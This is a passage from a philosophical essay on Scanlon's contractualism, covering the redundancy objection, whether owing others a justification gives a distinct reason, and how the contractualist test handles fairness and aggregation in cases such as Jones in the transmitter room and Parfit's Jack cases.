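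Scanlon also admits that someone could refuse to look for anything behind morality. On this view, moral facts are "normatively self-supporting", so that an act's being wrong is sufficient reason not to do it, with no further explanation. His approach doesn't rule this option out from the start. He thinks the alternatives leave too much unexplained, but this comparison doesn't refute them. His final claims also compare theories. Contractualism seems to him more informative about the content of morality than utilitarianism, and its answer to the question of acceptance more appealing. If critics think that judgments about people's reasons are too unclear to support contractualism, he asks what account they would put in its place.

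### Whether a higher-level fact explains or only summarizes

Parfit says that unjustifiability makes acts wrong, as did Scanlon in 2004. But "unjustifiability" might just be a convenient way to refer to many different facts that make acts wrong. Chappell (2020) argues in *The Right Wrong-Makers* that standard statements of moral theories tend to summarize what makes acts wrong rather than state it directly.

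Suppose I randomly kick Joe in the shins. We can explain why this was wrong by citing a property that all wrong acts share, which Chappell calls a criterial explanation, or by saying that it gratuitously harmed Joe, which he calls a ground-level explanation. He considers both legitimate but thinks that the harm to Joe is the fundamental wrong-maker. To show why, he uses Ross's theory, on which an act is wrong when it goes against the balance of one's duties. Nobody thinks that a follower of Ross must object to the kick because of an unfavourable balance, since the balance is the result of weighing considerations such as the harm to Joe.

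Chappell assumes that wrong acts are not all wrong for the same reason, as they would be if the property they all share were the only thing that made them wrong. He also holds that good people are moved by the features that make acts right or wrong. He cites Michael Stocker's example of a hospital patient who learns that his friend visited out of duty rather than concern for him. Chappell thinks someone who cares about total happiness but not about particular people has a similar fault. He says contractualists, too, can properly care about more concrete things than whether they are conforming to principles that no one could reasonably reject.

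In a footnote Chappell allows that the shared property may be a wrong-maker in a derivative sense. Parfit's "highest level" property might be no more than that. If so, Thomson could readily accept Parfit's revised formula, since she thought that Scanlon's principle might be a necessary truth. She would say that unjustifiability is common to all wrong acts and is a convenient way to group cruelty, disloyalty and the rest, but that those particular features make the acts wrong. But Parfit wanted unjustifiability to "unify, and help to explain" the more particular wrong-makers, and a property that only summarizes them can unify them without explaining them.

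An abstract property can still be fundamental, though. Chappell imagines a believer who thinks that we ought to relieve suffering only because God happens to have commanded it. On the believer's view, the suffering matters only because of the command, so the command is the real right-maker even though it is more abstract. This suggests testing contractualism by asking whether the concrete facts about an act matter by themselves or only because of what people could reject.

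Pain clearly matters by itself. Scanlon says that we have reason to prevent and relieve the pain of animals, which can't accept or reject principles. So when I kick Joe, his pain matters whether or not the kick can be justified, and "no one could justify this" looks like a summary of the harm.

Scanlon contrasts invasions of privacy with killing or misleading people, which we would have reason to object to whatever principles others accepted. As he points out, we have reason to want parts of our lives kept from view whatever the local customs are, but we need conventions to settle which ways of finding out about people are off limits, and those conventions could vary. For example, reading a postcard on a neighbour's doormat may be wrong in a town where people treat postcards like sealed letters, but not in one where everyone treats them as public. Scanlon thinks that invasions of privacy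 can be wrong, even if they have no other bad effects, simply because they violate a convention that people need and that is not unfair or unnecessarily burdensome.

So reading the postcard has no fixed weight for unjustifiability to summarize. A critic can reply that reading it is wrong because it violates a reasonable convention, and that no further explanation is needed. But a convention is reasonable, in this sense, when nobody has a sufficient objection to it, so the critic has replaced Scanlon's formula with a very similar one.

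Parfit's other senses of "wrong" suggest that unjustifiability might also help explain indignation. A dentist and a sadist may cause the same pain. The sadist's victim has plenty of reason for indignation, but the dentist's patient has none, because the dentist can justify the pain to her. So the pain alone doesn't explain the indignation. Chappell would say that the absence of a justification only *enables* the pain to make the act wrong, much as the absence of a terrorist attack lets Cheater's disloyalty count decisively. He worries that if we make such absences part of what makes an act wrong, the victim's suffering will no longer be central to moral concern.

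That seems right about what should stop someone from hurting people, but less right about indignation. The sadist's victim resents both her pain and being hurt by someone who had no defence to offer her. Unjustifiability therefore seems to explain why people have reason to be indignant better than it explains what a decent person should care about before acting, which counts in favour of Parfit's choice of senses.

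Parfit gives another reason to doubt that calling an act wrong merely summarizes the reasons against it. Some people believe that artificial birth control is wrong because it is artificial. Few people would think that artificiality gave us a decisive reason against birth control if it did not make birth control wrong. So if there is a decisive reason not to use birth control, the wrongness must provide at least part of it. But most people who see nothing bad about artificiality conclude that birth control isn't wrong, which weakens the example. It shows that a feature could in principle make an act wrong without already being a decisive reason against it, but a real wrong that works this way would be a better example. The man who lets the gas out of his refrigerator is a more promising candidate, since the harm he does is negligible and he still seems to act wrongly.

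### The same challenge to consequentialism

Consequentialists can't use the redundancy objection against Scanlon without facing it themselves. On their view, torturing a baby for fun is wrong because it fails to maximize value. This is at least as hard to believe as Scanlon's explanation. The torture makes the outcome worse because the baby is in agony. But the agony already seems to make the act wrong, so failing to maximize value appears to add nothing to the explanation.

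Stratton-Lake, who defended Scanlon in 2003, made a related objection to consequentialism in 2011. As Chappell reports it, he argued that if acts are right because they produce the best outcome, good people would tend to be moved by the thought of producing it. He also argued that consequentialists can't explain how a victim has been wronged, because if failing to make the world as good as possible wronged anyone, it would wrong the world, which makes no sense.

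Chappell replies that "fails to maximize value" is only a criterion of wrongness. A utilitarian can say that each person's welfare matters separately, that harming Joe is what makes the kick wrong, and that I wrong people by giving their interests too little weight. On this view, if I harm Joe to give Jane a benefit smaller than the harm, I have wronged Joe. If Jane's benefit is greater than Joe's harm, but I could have used the opportunity to help Kim even more, I have wronged Kim instead. If the only better option was to create a new and very happy person, I have acted wrongly but wronged no one in particular.

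This is a good defence of consequentialism, but it requires the consequentialist to concede most of what the redundancy objection claims. The general property isn't what fundamentally makes acts wrong, and consequentialism survives because it doesn't need that property to be fundamental. Scanlon can make the same concession, so the objection gives us no reason to prefer consequentialism to contractualism. It doesn't favour Ross either, provided that he has a general formula. Only someone who denies that wrong acts share any statable property avoids the challenge.

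In Chappell's terms, Thomson's question about torture concerns grounds, while Pettit's question about what right acts have in common concerns the criterion. "No one could reasonably object to them" may be a good answer to Pettit's question even if it is a poor answer to Thomson's. And if Pettit answers that right acts promote the most neutral value, Thomson can object that this isn't why we mustn't torture babies.

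Act utilitarianism and Scanlon's contractualism differ in how closely their criteria are tied to the underlying facts. For an act utilitarian, the value of an outcome consists of what happens to particular people, so a criterion about total value clearly summarizes harms to Joe and Jane. Scanlon's criterion also depends on how people in general would fare under a principle. When Ben tells Ana's secret and she doesn't mind, or a drunk driver gets home safely, the act may have done no harm for the criterion to summarize. A contractualist then has to look for other grounds, such as the promise Ben broke or the risk the driver imposed on others. Rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best effects, face a similar problem. In such cases the criterion is less redundant, because we can't reach its verdict by adding up what the act did to people,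 but it is also harder to say which fact about the act should have moved the agent.

Scanlon can't fully agree with Chappell, though. Chappell thinks that caring only about a theory's criterion is a mistake similar to desiring goodness as such, which he compares to walking towards the arrow on a sign instead of going where it points. A consequentialist can accept this and tell people to care about Joe. Scanlon can likewise tell Ben to care about Ana and about keeping his word to her, but his answer to the question of acceptance requires that Ben also have reason to care about whether he could justify himself to her.

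## The view that owing others a justification gives a reason of its own

If Ben already cares about Ana and about keeping his word, it isn't obvious why he should also care whether he could justify himself to her. Scanlon's question of acceptance is what reason the wrongness of an act gives to people who take it seriously. In *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, Pamela Hieronymi separates this from the question of how moral judgments move people at all, which occupied much of twentieth-century ethics. Scanlon is not looking for a psychological mechanism, or for an argument that would convert someone who cares nothing for morality.

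It is fairly easy to say what is bad about other kinds of fault. Failing to floss can lead to gum disease, and imprudence in general damages one's own well-being. Hieronymi adds that bad grammar hinders communication and bad strategy makes it harder to achieve one's aim. But when people try to say what is so bad about acting wrongly, their answers range from disobeying God to spoiling the harmony of one's soul.

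### Between a circular answer and a bribe

Prichard's dilemma rules out many of these answers, because moral ones seem circular and selfish ones are, as Scanlon puts it in his 2025 collection, more like a bribe. He takes an example of a better kind of answer from Plato's *Gorgias*, where Socrates says that only people with disordered souls act unjustly, and that nothing matters more than the health of one's soul. Scanlon doesn't find this very convincing, but he thinks it has the right form. One could want a healthy soul without already caring about morality, and wanting it doesn't seem like taking a bribe.

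Scanlon's own candidate is mutual recognition, the relation in which people stand when they live with one another on terms that no one could reasonably reject. He admits that it is much less personal than friendship, but he still calls it a relation because people who realise that they can't justify what they have done feel estranged from those around them. Travis Rieder (2015), in *How to Solve Prichard's Dilemma*, points out that acting justifiably is part of this relation, rather than a means to it in the way that flossing is a means to healthy gums. If Ben tells Ana's secret and she never finds out, they may get on as well as ever, but he is no longer living with her on terms that she couldn't reasonably reject.

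According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this relation matters because the distinctive value of human life lies in our capacity to assess reasons and justifications. We respond properly to that value by treating people according to principles they could not reasonably reject. Hieronymi explains what this implies if you stomp on my foot for fun. The pain is part of the reason you shouldn't have done it, but on her account you have also denied me my standing to help decide the terms on which we live together. I will mind the stomp far more than stubbing my toe, even though it may hurt less. A critic could say I mind it more because you enjoy my pain. Hieronymi replies that we would still need to know why your enjoyment is objectionable, though many people will think this needs no explanation.

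Rieder thinks Scanlon's answer is still too close to the circular side of the dilemma. If acting rightly is acting justifiably, and mutual recognition is living with others on justifiable terms, then the appeal of mutual recognition may just be the appeal of acting rightly. This criticism seems a little harsh. People who move into a shared house usually want rules that all of them can live with, and may feel uneasy about gaining from a rule to which one of them has a good objection. We can understand that wish without using the word "wrong". But housemates live together, and Scanlon needs us to have reason to want the same thing with strangers, where the wish is harder to distinguish from wanting to be moral.

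To strengthen the answer, Rieder takes up Scanlon's example of a friend who would steal a kidney for you if you needed one. Such a friend is unnerving because he leaves your own kidneys alone only as long as he likes you. Rieder thinks the example is about intimacy. People close to us can easily hurt us, so we have reason to keep our distance from anyone who doesn't care about justifying himself to others. Caring about this therefore tends to make intimate relationships possible, and we can see why those are worth having without a moral theory.

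Rieder doesn't want the appeal to intimacy to replace Scanlon's answer. It would be disheartening to hear a woman say that she refrained from murder for the sake of her relationship with her partner, and someone whom everybody hates might gain no intimacy by behaving well. So he combines the two answers, holding that decent people act on the value of mutual recognition and that the value of intimacy shows why mutual recognition is worth caring about even from outside morality. But friends can keep their distance only from people whose attitudes they know, so a man who conceals his indifference to strangers may have as many close friends as anyone else. Replying that those aren't friendships of the best kind seems to make a moral judgment about friendship, and Rieder wanted a reason without moral content.

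Gerald Dworkin, in *Contractualism and the normativity of principles* (2002), argues that contractualist principles bind only people who seek agreement on principles that no one could reject. Scanlon can say that everyone has reason to seek such agreement, whether or not they care about it. If he can't defend that claim, the redundancy objection becomes stronger. A torturer with no interest in living on shared terms presumably still has a reason to stop, and the most obvious one is his victim's pain.

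### Ridge on how the victim's reason reaches the torturer

Stratton-Lake advised Scanlon to stop treating wrongness as a reason, since the cruelty of torture is already reason enough not to do it. Michael Ridge thinks that cruelty can't do this work without help from justifiability. Ridge (2001), in *Saving Scanlon*, had argued that most critics overlook Scanlon's requirement that objections to a principle be agent-relative. Ridge (2003), in *Contractualism and the new and improved redundancy objection*, uses the same point to answer Stratton-Lake. As Suikkanen presents the argument, it concerns a man who is deciding whether to torture someone for fun:

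1. His reason for doing it is that he would enjoy it.
2. The victim's reason for rejecting any principle that permits it is "It would hurt me".
3. He doesn't have that reason, because it wouldn't hurt him.
4. So something must explain how her reason for not wanting to be tortured gives him a reason not to torture her.
5. He has reason to be able to justify his conduct to others, and he couldn't justify this to her, because torture is awful to undergo and he can have fun in other ways.
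6. So his reason not to torture her comes from the demand for justifiability.

The critics assumed that the victim's pain gives her a reason to reject the principle and also gives the torturer a reason to stop, so he needn't think about justifying himself. On Ridge's account, her pain gives him a reason only because he has to justify himself to her. Suikkanen adds that if he follows a principle she can't reasonably reject, he acknowledges her as someone who can assess reasons rather than as an object for his enjoyment. If he tortures her, he also shows the rest of us that he is unwilling to live with us on terms we could all accept.

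Step 3 is true, but it isn't enough to establish step 4. If Ana is thirsty and I have the water jug, "I am thirsty" is her reason to drink, not mine. But her thirst is still a reason for me to pass her the jug, and most people wouldn't think we need a further explanation of why it matters to me. To reach step 4, Ridge needs to show that "It would hurt her" isn't by itself a good enough reason for the torturer.

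Suikkanen, who sympathises with the argument, considers an objection along these lines. Everyone has reason to reduce suffering, which is why it seems rational to give money to organisations that work against torture. The torturer only has to give up his fun to reduce suffering. So he has an agent-neutral reason to stop, based on the victim's pain, even though he lacks the victim's agent-relative reason. Justifiability again seems unnecessary.

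One possible reply draws on a 2000 article by Joshua Gert and its example of a charity that reduces torture. Giving money to the charity is rational, but seeing a film instead is at least as rational. This suggests that the agent-neutral reason to reduce suffering is surprisingly weak. Yet the reason not to torture someone is so strong that nobody may set it aside for an evening's entertainment. Suikkanen suggests that the agent-neutral reason may need support from the reason that wrongness provides.

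The comparison is not quite fair, because the money for a cinema ticket buys a small and uncertain reduction in torture somewhere in the world, whereas the torturer can certainly prevent a whole session of it by giving up one evening's fun. If the price of the ticket would certainly save one particular person from torture tonight, it would be appalling to see the film instead. Scanlon reacted in much the same way to Singer's article on famine. The film example also concerns what it is rational to do, and an act can be rational and still be wrong. So the agent-neutral reason is probably stronger than the example suggests.

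Most people think it is worse to torture someone than to see a film while someone else tortures her. The amount of suffering is the same, so an agent-neutral reason to reduce it can't explain the difference. An agent-relative reason could, but it needn't be about justifiability. The torturer has the reason "I would be hurting her", which is agent-relative because it refers back to the person who has it. Ross thought our duty not to injure others is stricter than our duty to do them good, so he could accept everything the film example is meant to show without mentioning justifiability. Ruling out the agent-neutral reason is therefore not enough to establish Ridge's conclusion.

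Contractualists can try to explain what Ross takes as basic. A ban on torture deprives would-be torturers of only one kind of amusement, but we could object that a principle requiring us to skip a film whenever the money could reduce suffering would leave us hardly any life of our own. That may be why we are free to see films but not to torture people. The explanation also fits the case where the price of a ticket would save someone from torture tonight, because we would give up very little under a principle requiring that rescue. But it doesn't explain why, in that case, torturing her would be worse than leaving her to be tortured, since the person objecting to either principle would lose only an evening's fun. And even where it does explain why the torturer must stop, he has the reason it describes only if he has reason to care what other people could object to.

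### A drunk driver who hurts nobody

Suikkanen prefers to base his argument on a drunk driver who gets home without hurting anyone. Her trip causes no injuries that could give her a reason against it, so he concludes that her reason must come from the wrongness of what she does.

A critic can instead cite the risk to explain why ordinary drunk driving is wrong. Suppose that one such trip in 20,000 kills someone (the figure is invented). Although the risk on any one trip is small, most of us would think it outrageous to impose it on other people to save something as small as a taxi fare. To test Suikkanen's claim, we need a driver who has good grounds for thinking she won't hurt anyone.

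Such a case is surprisingly hard to find. If a driver who has been drinking goes slowly round her own fenced field, nobody else has reason to reject a principle that lets her do so, and she hasn't wronged anyone. We need a trip that she has good reason to think safe, but that principles nobody could reasonably reject still forbid. Suppose she is a professional driver, and a laboratory study found that she drives exactly as well after three glasses of wine as she does sober. One night she drinks three glasses and drives home, putting other people at no more risk than a sober driver would. But a principle that let people drive after drinking whenever they had good grounds for thinking themselves safe would get some of us killed, because drinking makes people worse at judging whether they are safe. Others could reasonably reject that principle, so it seems that she should have taken a taxi like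 everyone else.

If she has acted wrongly, the risk she imposed doesn't explain why. A better explanation is that she made an exception for herself on grounds that others can't check and that many drunk people would wrongly think they had. This is close to the reason Suikkanen is looking for. But it is much less clear than in the original case that she has done anything wrong. Some people will say that she has only broken a sensible law, and others will say that the right principle makes an exception for drivers with laboratory results like hers. As we remove more of the risk, we become less certain that there is any wrongness left to explain. The man with the old refrigerator is a better example for Suikkanen, because he clearly seems to be taking advantage of everyone who makes the trip to the depot.

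Suikkanen also uses failed attempts at murder and torture, which may harm nobody. He thinks they are wrong because acts of that type usually cause suffering, which gives people reason to reject principles permitting them. These cases are less convincing than the drunk-driving case. A man who points a gun at his neighbour and pulls the trigger expects to kill him, and that is reason enough not to do it, even if the gun then jams. Parfit's distinction between what we ought to do given the facts and what we ought to do given our evidence accounts for such cases. Suikkanen also argues that the reason against a failed attempt must apply to a successful one too. He is probably right, but that reason may simply be that the neighbour was likely to die.

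### Acting for more than one reason

Suikkanen (2005), in *Contractualist Account of Reasons for Being Moral Defended*, offers a more modest defence, which doesn't require cases where the harm is missing. Someone who always drinks orange juice for the taste, without knowing that it is healthy, still has a second reason to drink it, which is that it is healthy. Similarly, the fact that an act would hurt someone may be enough to stop me from doing it, but the fact that I couldn't justify it can still be another reason not to do it.

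The comparison with orange juice is less helpful than it looks, because the juice would be healthy even if it tasted horrible, whereas hurting people is unjustifiable largely because it is painful. A critic will therefore suspect Suikkanen of counting the pain twice. To answer this, he needs something like Hieronymi's claim that when you stomp on my foot, you deny my standing as well as hurting me. If she is right, the denial of standing counts against the act in addition to the pain.

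Some critics think it would be bad to act on this reason even if it exists. Bernard Williams hinted that someone who thought about justifiability in this way would have "one thought too many". Suikkanen examines this worry by complicating Stocker's example of a hospital visit. The patient, Harry, has a friend who would like to cheer him up but is afraid of hospitals. The friend hesitates, realises that he couldn't justify staying at home, and goes. Harry then complains that his friend came only because he wanted to act justifiably.

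Rahul Kumar's work suggests one defence, which makes the friend's motive part of the act. The friend then has to justify visiting Harry *out of friendship*, so he can't do his duty without acting as a friend. Suikkanen rejects this because people can do the same thing from different motives. He argues instead that when we recognise several reasons, we don't choose which to act on. The friend knows that Harry is depressed and that he owes Harry a justification, and he can't deliberately forget either fact. So he visits for both reasons, and it isn't insulting to regard Harry as someone he must answer to.

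A friend who came only when his affection was stronger than his fear might not come next time, though Harry may still wish that friendship had been enough. Suikkanen mentions Scanlon's phrase "normative backstops" for reasons that stay in the background while we act on other reasons, and this seems a good description of the reason we have when we owe others a justification. If Ben is fond of Ana, he need not think about justifiability at all when the friend asks about her, but he may need to on the day after he and Ana have quarrelled.

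R. Jay Wallace has a different doubt about the ideal of mutual recognition. In a 2002 article that Suikkanen quotes, he calls it "rather bloodless" because it is detached from the warmth, understanding and emotional support of closer relationships. He therefore suggests that Scanlon should also count how acting justifiably benefits the agent. People who can justify their conduct can stand by it and look others in the eye, which improves their lives much as success in a personal project does. Suikkanen adds that they benefit from cooperation and are protected from the burdens that moral principles exist to prevent.

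Cooperation and protection look rather like a bribe, since a person could get most of their benefits by seeming trustworthy. Wallace has in mind being able to stand by one's conduct, which a practised liar can't get by pretending, even if he can look Ana in the eye after betraying her. Still, this can't be Ben's main reason for keeping quiet. If he mostly wanted to feel good about himself, Ana could complain as Harry did, and with more justice. Hieronymi's account seems better here because it bases Ben's reason on Ana's standing rather than on how his own life would go.

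Suikkanen assesses how strong this reason is by discussing a case of Marcia Baron's that Susan Mendus uses against Scanlon. A parent's child is seriously ill and the waiting list for treatment is dangerously long, but the parent could pull strings to have the child treated in time. Baron says that we expect parents in this position to be badly tempted and would think less of one who wasn't. Suikkanen adds that we would also think less of a parent who pulled strings without seeing anything wrong with it.

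The case is also a good test of redundancy. Suppose pulling strings would delay the treatment of another child who is in just as much danger. Since the harm would be equally bad either way, the agent-neutral reason to reduce suffering doesn't favour either choice, and the parent's love for the child strongly favours pulling strings. If these were the only reasons, the parent should have no qualms. Whether the parent would be injuring the other child, and so has a further reason not to pull strings, depends on who had a claim to the place. If the parent's own child had been ahead on the list from the start, the other child would have waited just as long and nobody would have injured him.

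The real objection seems to be that the other parents love their children too, and this parent couldn't explain to them why one child should go first. A critic can call this unfairness and say that unfairness is reason enough. But unlike pain, the unfairness of pulling strings is hard to describe without mentioning what the other parents could object to. Suikkanen allows that the child's need might outweigh this reason. That would not be much of a problem for Scanlon, since he claims only that wrongness is nearly always decisive.

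### Babies and others who cannot ask for a justification

As Suikkanen admits, Ridge's argument doesn't readily extend to Thomson's example of torturing babies for fun. If a torturer owes his victim a justification because she can assess reasons, it is unclear why he would owe one to a baby, who can't. Several philosophers, including Wallace, have pressed this point.

Suikkanen replies that the baby will grow into an adult. He also appeals to Scanlon's idea of a trustee, an imagined representative who could demand a justification on the baby's behalf. But torturing a baby who has only a week to live would be just as wrong, so the baby's future can't be what matters. Some people also never acquire the ability to assess reasons. Suikkanen's survey of contractualism lists the treatment of cognitively limited human beings among the standard objections to the theory.

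The trustee is more useful, at least for deciding which principles people could reject. A trustee can object that torture would hurt the baby, and the torturer has nothing nearly as strong to say in reply. It is less clear how a trustee helps explain the torturer's reason to stop. He can't stand in a relation of mutual recognition with the baby, or with the trustee, who is imaginary. Suikkanen is right that torturing anyone would damage the torturer's real relations with the rest of us. But his main reason to stop should be about the baby rather than those relations.

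The most plausible view is that the baby's pain gives the torturer a reason directly, as Scanlon thinks the pain of animals does. If a baby's pain can give the torturer a reason without any demand for justification, so can an adult's, which weakens Ridge's argument about adults. Ridge's defenders might reply that such direct reasons are weak, as the film example was meant to show, and need justifiability to strengthen them when the victim is an adult. But the reason against torturing a baby is certainly no weaker than the reason against torturing an adult.

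The demand for justification could still give the torturer an additional reason when his victim is an adult. She can tell him to stop and ask what right he has to do this to her, which a baby can't do. If he carries on, he ignores her objection as well as her pain. This is roughly what Hieronymi means by denying someone's standing. The additional reason is easier to see when you stomp on my foot, because the agony of torture is so terrible that any other reason to stop hardly seems to matter.

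## What the test adds to moral verdicts

Even if owing Ana a justification gives Ben a further reason to keep her secret, he might learn nothing from Scanlon's test about what to do that he couldn't have worked out by weighing the hurt and the broken promise directly. People might use their existing moral beliefs to apply the test, so that its verdicts only repeat those beliefs. Or the test might always give the same verdicts as some simpler method, such as adding up everyone's gains and losses.

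### Hooker's spare wheel

If people weigh objections by relying on their moral convictions, as Hooker suspects, contractualism is redundant, because those convictions already determine the verdict and the test adds nothing. Suikkanen lists Joseph Raz among the other philosophers who make this charge of circularity.

*Grounding Deliberative Contractualism* (Hogan 2016) reports an example from Nicholas Southwood. The chief executive of a multinational company wants to keep labour costs down, and its workers want to escape poverty. We treat the workers' reason as relevant and the executive's as irrelevant, and Southwood thinks we do so only because we have already judged the situation morally. But we can count the executive's reason and still find it much weaker than a worker's, since almost anyone would rather lose a bonus than go hungry.

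Southwood's question about how to weigh relevant reasons is harder. Suppose officials could lift a village out of poverty only by taking away much of the villagers' control over how they live. People have reason to object both to poverty and to losing control, and Southwood thinks we need a prior moral judgment to determine which objection is stronger.

Suikkanen replies that we have two sets of intuitions, one about which acts are wrong and one about what we have reason to avoid in our own lives. The test uses the second set, which we can correct. Scanlon's Rescue Principle, for example, requires us to prevent something very bad when we can do so at slight or even moderate cost. People who want a weaker principle may say that constant rescuing would leave them no life of their own. Suikkanen points out that taxes and fire departments let people help a great deal with little interruption.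 Someone who learns this may have to accept a more demanding principle than she expected, so the test doesn't simply return her old beliefs. But she could learn the same thing while weighing duties as Ross recommends, so her change of mind doesn't show that she needed the test.

Suikkanen reports in *Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism and Scanlon's Contractualism* that Hooker concluded the spare-wheel objection works only against testing principles one at a time. When Scanlon tests a principle about promises, he holds the principles for other areas of life fixed, and these bring in moral distinctions. Comparing complete moral codes removes this one source of circularity, because we don't hold any principle fixed. But someone comparing two codes still has to decide whose complaint is strongest, so Southwood's question about the villagers comes up again.

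### A lawn and a privileged minority

Suikkanen's other defence is that people applying the test cite only the descriptive part of a thick concept. This didn't fit cruelty very well, and unfairness is a harder case because it is difficult to describe without moral terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lawn that will survive as long as 90 per cent of people keep off it, and a rule that lets only the members of a privileged racial minority walk there. Everyone else seems to have a good objection to this rule, even if the alternative is that nobody walks on the grass.

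Suikkanen says that someone who complains of unfairness can cite a rule's concrete effects on her life and the fact that it applies different standards to her. But a rule that lets only gardeners walk on the grass has both features, and hardly anyone would call it unfair. An exemption based on race would be unfair because race, unlike the gardeners' need to reach the flower beds, is no reason for an exemption. That is a judgment about reasons, and Scanlon could fairly say that it isn't yet a judgment about right and wrong.

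The strength of the complaint is harder to explain. Suppose the minority makes up exactly a tenth of the population, and the alternative is a rota that gives everyone one day in ten on the grass. Each member of the minority would lose nine days in ten under the rota, while each of the others loses only one day in ten under the racial rule. If days on the grass were all that mattered, a one-against-one comparison would favour the racial rule. Adding up the days wouldn't count against it either, because the total is the same. So the complaint about race has to outweigh a much larger loss of time on the grass, and "the rule applies different standards to me" doesn't explain why it should.

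Perhaps the minority's nine days shouldn't count at all. Suikkanen borrows from Garrett Cullity the idea of an underminer, a fact that stops something else from being a reason. If there is an accident next door just before your party, the fun you would have may no longer be a reason to hold it. Similarly, the fact that people enjoy a privilege only because of their race may undermine their complaint about losing it. I find this plausible, but it is hard to see how anyone could conclude this without already believing that racial privileges are unjust.

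Paletta's view that being reasonable means taking other people's interests into account isn't enough to show that the minority is unreasonable. Its members could consider everyone's interest in walking there, notice that the others would gain only one day each, and still keep their privilege. To call them unreasonable, we have to add that race gives nobody a greater claim. The encyclopedia adds something like this when it says that the racial rule fails to respect the excluded people's status as persons.

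The test therefore relies on some moral belief, at least in cases of unfairness. This may not matter much, since nearly everyone accepts that race gives nobody a greater claim, and people who start from that belief can still be surprised by the test's verdicts.

### Jones in the transmitter room

Scanlon imagines that a man called Jones has an accident in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. Electrical equipment has fallen on his arm and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, his rescuers would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. If they wait for the match to finish, he will be in agony for another hour. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching.

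Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an hour of this pain is as bad as 100,000 viewers each missing fifteen minutes of football. If we add up the losses, the rescuers should free Jones when 50,000 people are watching, but not when 100 million are, since the viewers' combined loss would then be a thousand times as great as his. If Jones's pain counted for more, it would just take a larger audience to outweigh it.

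On Scanlon's test, Jones can reject a principle that lets the rescuers wait, because it would leave him in agony for an hour. A viewer's only objection to a principle that requires the rescuers to act at once is that she would miss fifteen minutes of the match. If there were a million more viewers, each would have only the same weak objection. In a passage that Parfit quotes, Scanlon says that the sum of the viewers' benefits has no weight because "there is no individual who enjoys these benefits". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a reasonable viewer will withdraw her objection once she understands Jones's, whereas nobody can withdraw a pain because someone else's is worse. We can therefore settle the conflict without adding up benefits and harms.

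So Scanlon's test is not just a roundabout way of adding up gains and losses, though adding up is only one way to weigh the facts directly. A follower of Ross could say that missing part of a football match is too trivial to compete with agony. According to the encyclopedia, many rule consequentialists would also tell us to rescue Jones, because they think the rules with the best consequences require it. Since they agree with contractualism about this case, it gives contractualism no advantage over them.

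### Forty years for Jack

Parfit thinks Scanlon has misdiagnosed the utilitarians' mistake. According to Parfit, they are right to count people but wrong to think the distribution of benefits and burdens makes no difference. He argues for this with two medical cases in which Jack and several other people, all 25, have conditions that will shorten their lives.

In the unequal case, Jack will die at 30 without treatment, and the others will live to 70. Doctors can either give Jack forty more years, so that he also lives to 70, or give each of the others five more. In the equal case, everyone will die at 30 without treatment. The doctors can either give forty more years to Jack alone or give five more to everyone, including Jack.

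Suppose we simply add up the years. In the unequal case, eight others would together gain forty years, as many as Jack, and nine would gain more. In the equal case, Jack and seven others would together gain forty years from the shared treatment, as many as Jack could gain alone.

A one-against-one comparison favours Jack in both cases, however many others there are. In the unequal case, he stands to lose forty years and each of the others only five. In the equal case, he would lose thirty-five years under the shared treatment, dying at 35 instead of 70, while each of the others would lose five if only Jack were treated.

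Parfit agrees it is fairly plausible that the doctors should treat Jack in the unequal case even if there are twenty others, though not if there are very many. But he thinks it is clearly false that they should treat Jack alone in the equal case when they could help a million others. He would choose the shared treatment even if there were only six or seven others.

| Case | Adding up years | One against one | Parfit |
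|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal, twelve others | The others (60 against 40) | Jack (40 against 5) | Jack |
| Equal, six others | Jack (40 against 35) | Jack (35 against 5) | Everyone |
| Equal, seven others | A tie (40 against 40) | Jack (35 against 5) | Everyone |
| Equal, a million others | Everyone | Jack (35 against 5) | Everyone |

Parfit says that the other patients must be able to appeal to the greater total benefit they would receive together. But that can't fully explain his verdicts, because with seven others the totals are equal, and with six others the shared treatment produces five fewer years. In these cases he must be relying on how the years are distributed. It seems better for seven people to live to 35 than for one of them to live to 70 while the other six die at 30.

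Scanlon could try to account for distribution without letting people combine their objections. He already holds that being worse off can strengthen someone's claim, and Parfit urges him to give this idea more weight. In the equal case, the others could then object that they would die at 30, whereas Jack would live to 35 even under the shared treatment. But if this objection is stronger than Jack's, it is still stronger when there is only one other patient, so the doctors should let Jack and that patient both die at 35 rather than save Jack until 70. If it is weaker than Jack's, a million patients with the same objection can't change the result. Many people will think that one other patient might not be enough but that a million clearly are, and a strict one-against-one comparison can't accommodate that view.

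### Ways of letting numbers count

The usual defence of the individualist restriction is that it follows from the idea of justifying ourselves to each person. Murphy's *Nonlegislative Justification* quotes R. Jay Wallace, who finds Scanlon "surprisingly open" to relaxing it. Wallace wants contractualism to explain how we owe duties to particular people. He thinks it does this best if whether someone can reject a principle depends only on how that principle and its alternatives would affect individual lives, taken one at a time. Murphy replies that anyone with this aim shouldn't consider the effects of everyone's following a principle either, since those effects also go far beyond the people directly involved.

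Justifying ourselves to each person may not rule out mentioning numbers. The doctors could tell Jack that a million other people have just as much reason as he does to want to live past 30, and that the shared treatment gives everyone, including him, some of what they want. He may be bitterly disappointed, but the doctors have taken his interests seriously and given him a reason. We still have to judge whether that reason is better than "You would lose more than any one of them", and the word "each" doesn't settle that.

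In 1998 Scanlon allowed numbers to break ties between equal burdens, and suggested that they also count when one burden is not much smaller than another. This helps with a problem Hooker raises, about whether to save one person from death or a large group from paralysis. It doesn't help in the equal case, because five years is much less than thirty-five. On Scanlon's revised view, the reasons of many people can make it unreasonable for someone to reject a principle, which could justify the shared treatment. But then we need to know why a hundred million football fans couldn't make Jones's objection unreasonable too.

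Van Gils describes two options for Scanlon's followers. One is a version of the Relevance View, on which weaker claims can add up against a stronger one only if they are serious enough to be relevant to it. Five years of life might be relevant to thirty-five, so the million patients could outweigh Jack. But no audience could outweigh Jones, because fifteen minutes of football is not relevant to an hour of agony. The other option is a "mixed solution", which lets claims add up without restriction and appeals to several values to avoid the counterintuitive results or make them look less counterintuitive.

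The Relevance View fits these cases well. But we have to decide which claims are relevant, and if we draw the line wherever it produces the verdicts we already believe in, the test is redundant, which is Hooker's "spare wheel" objection. Suikkanen reports Hooker's complaint that such changes rely on moral assumptions and reduce how much contractualism explains.

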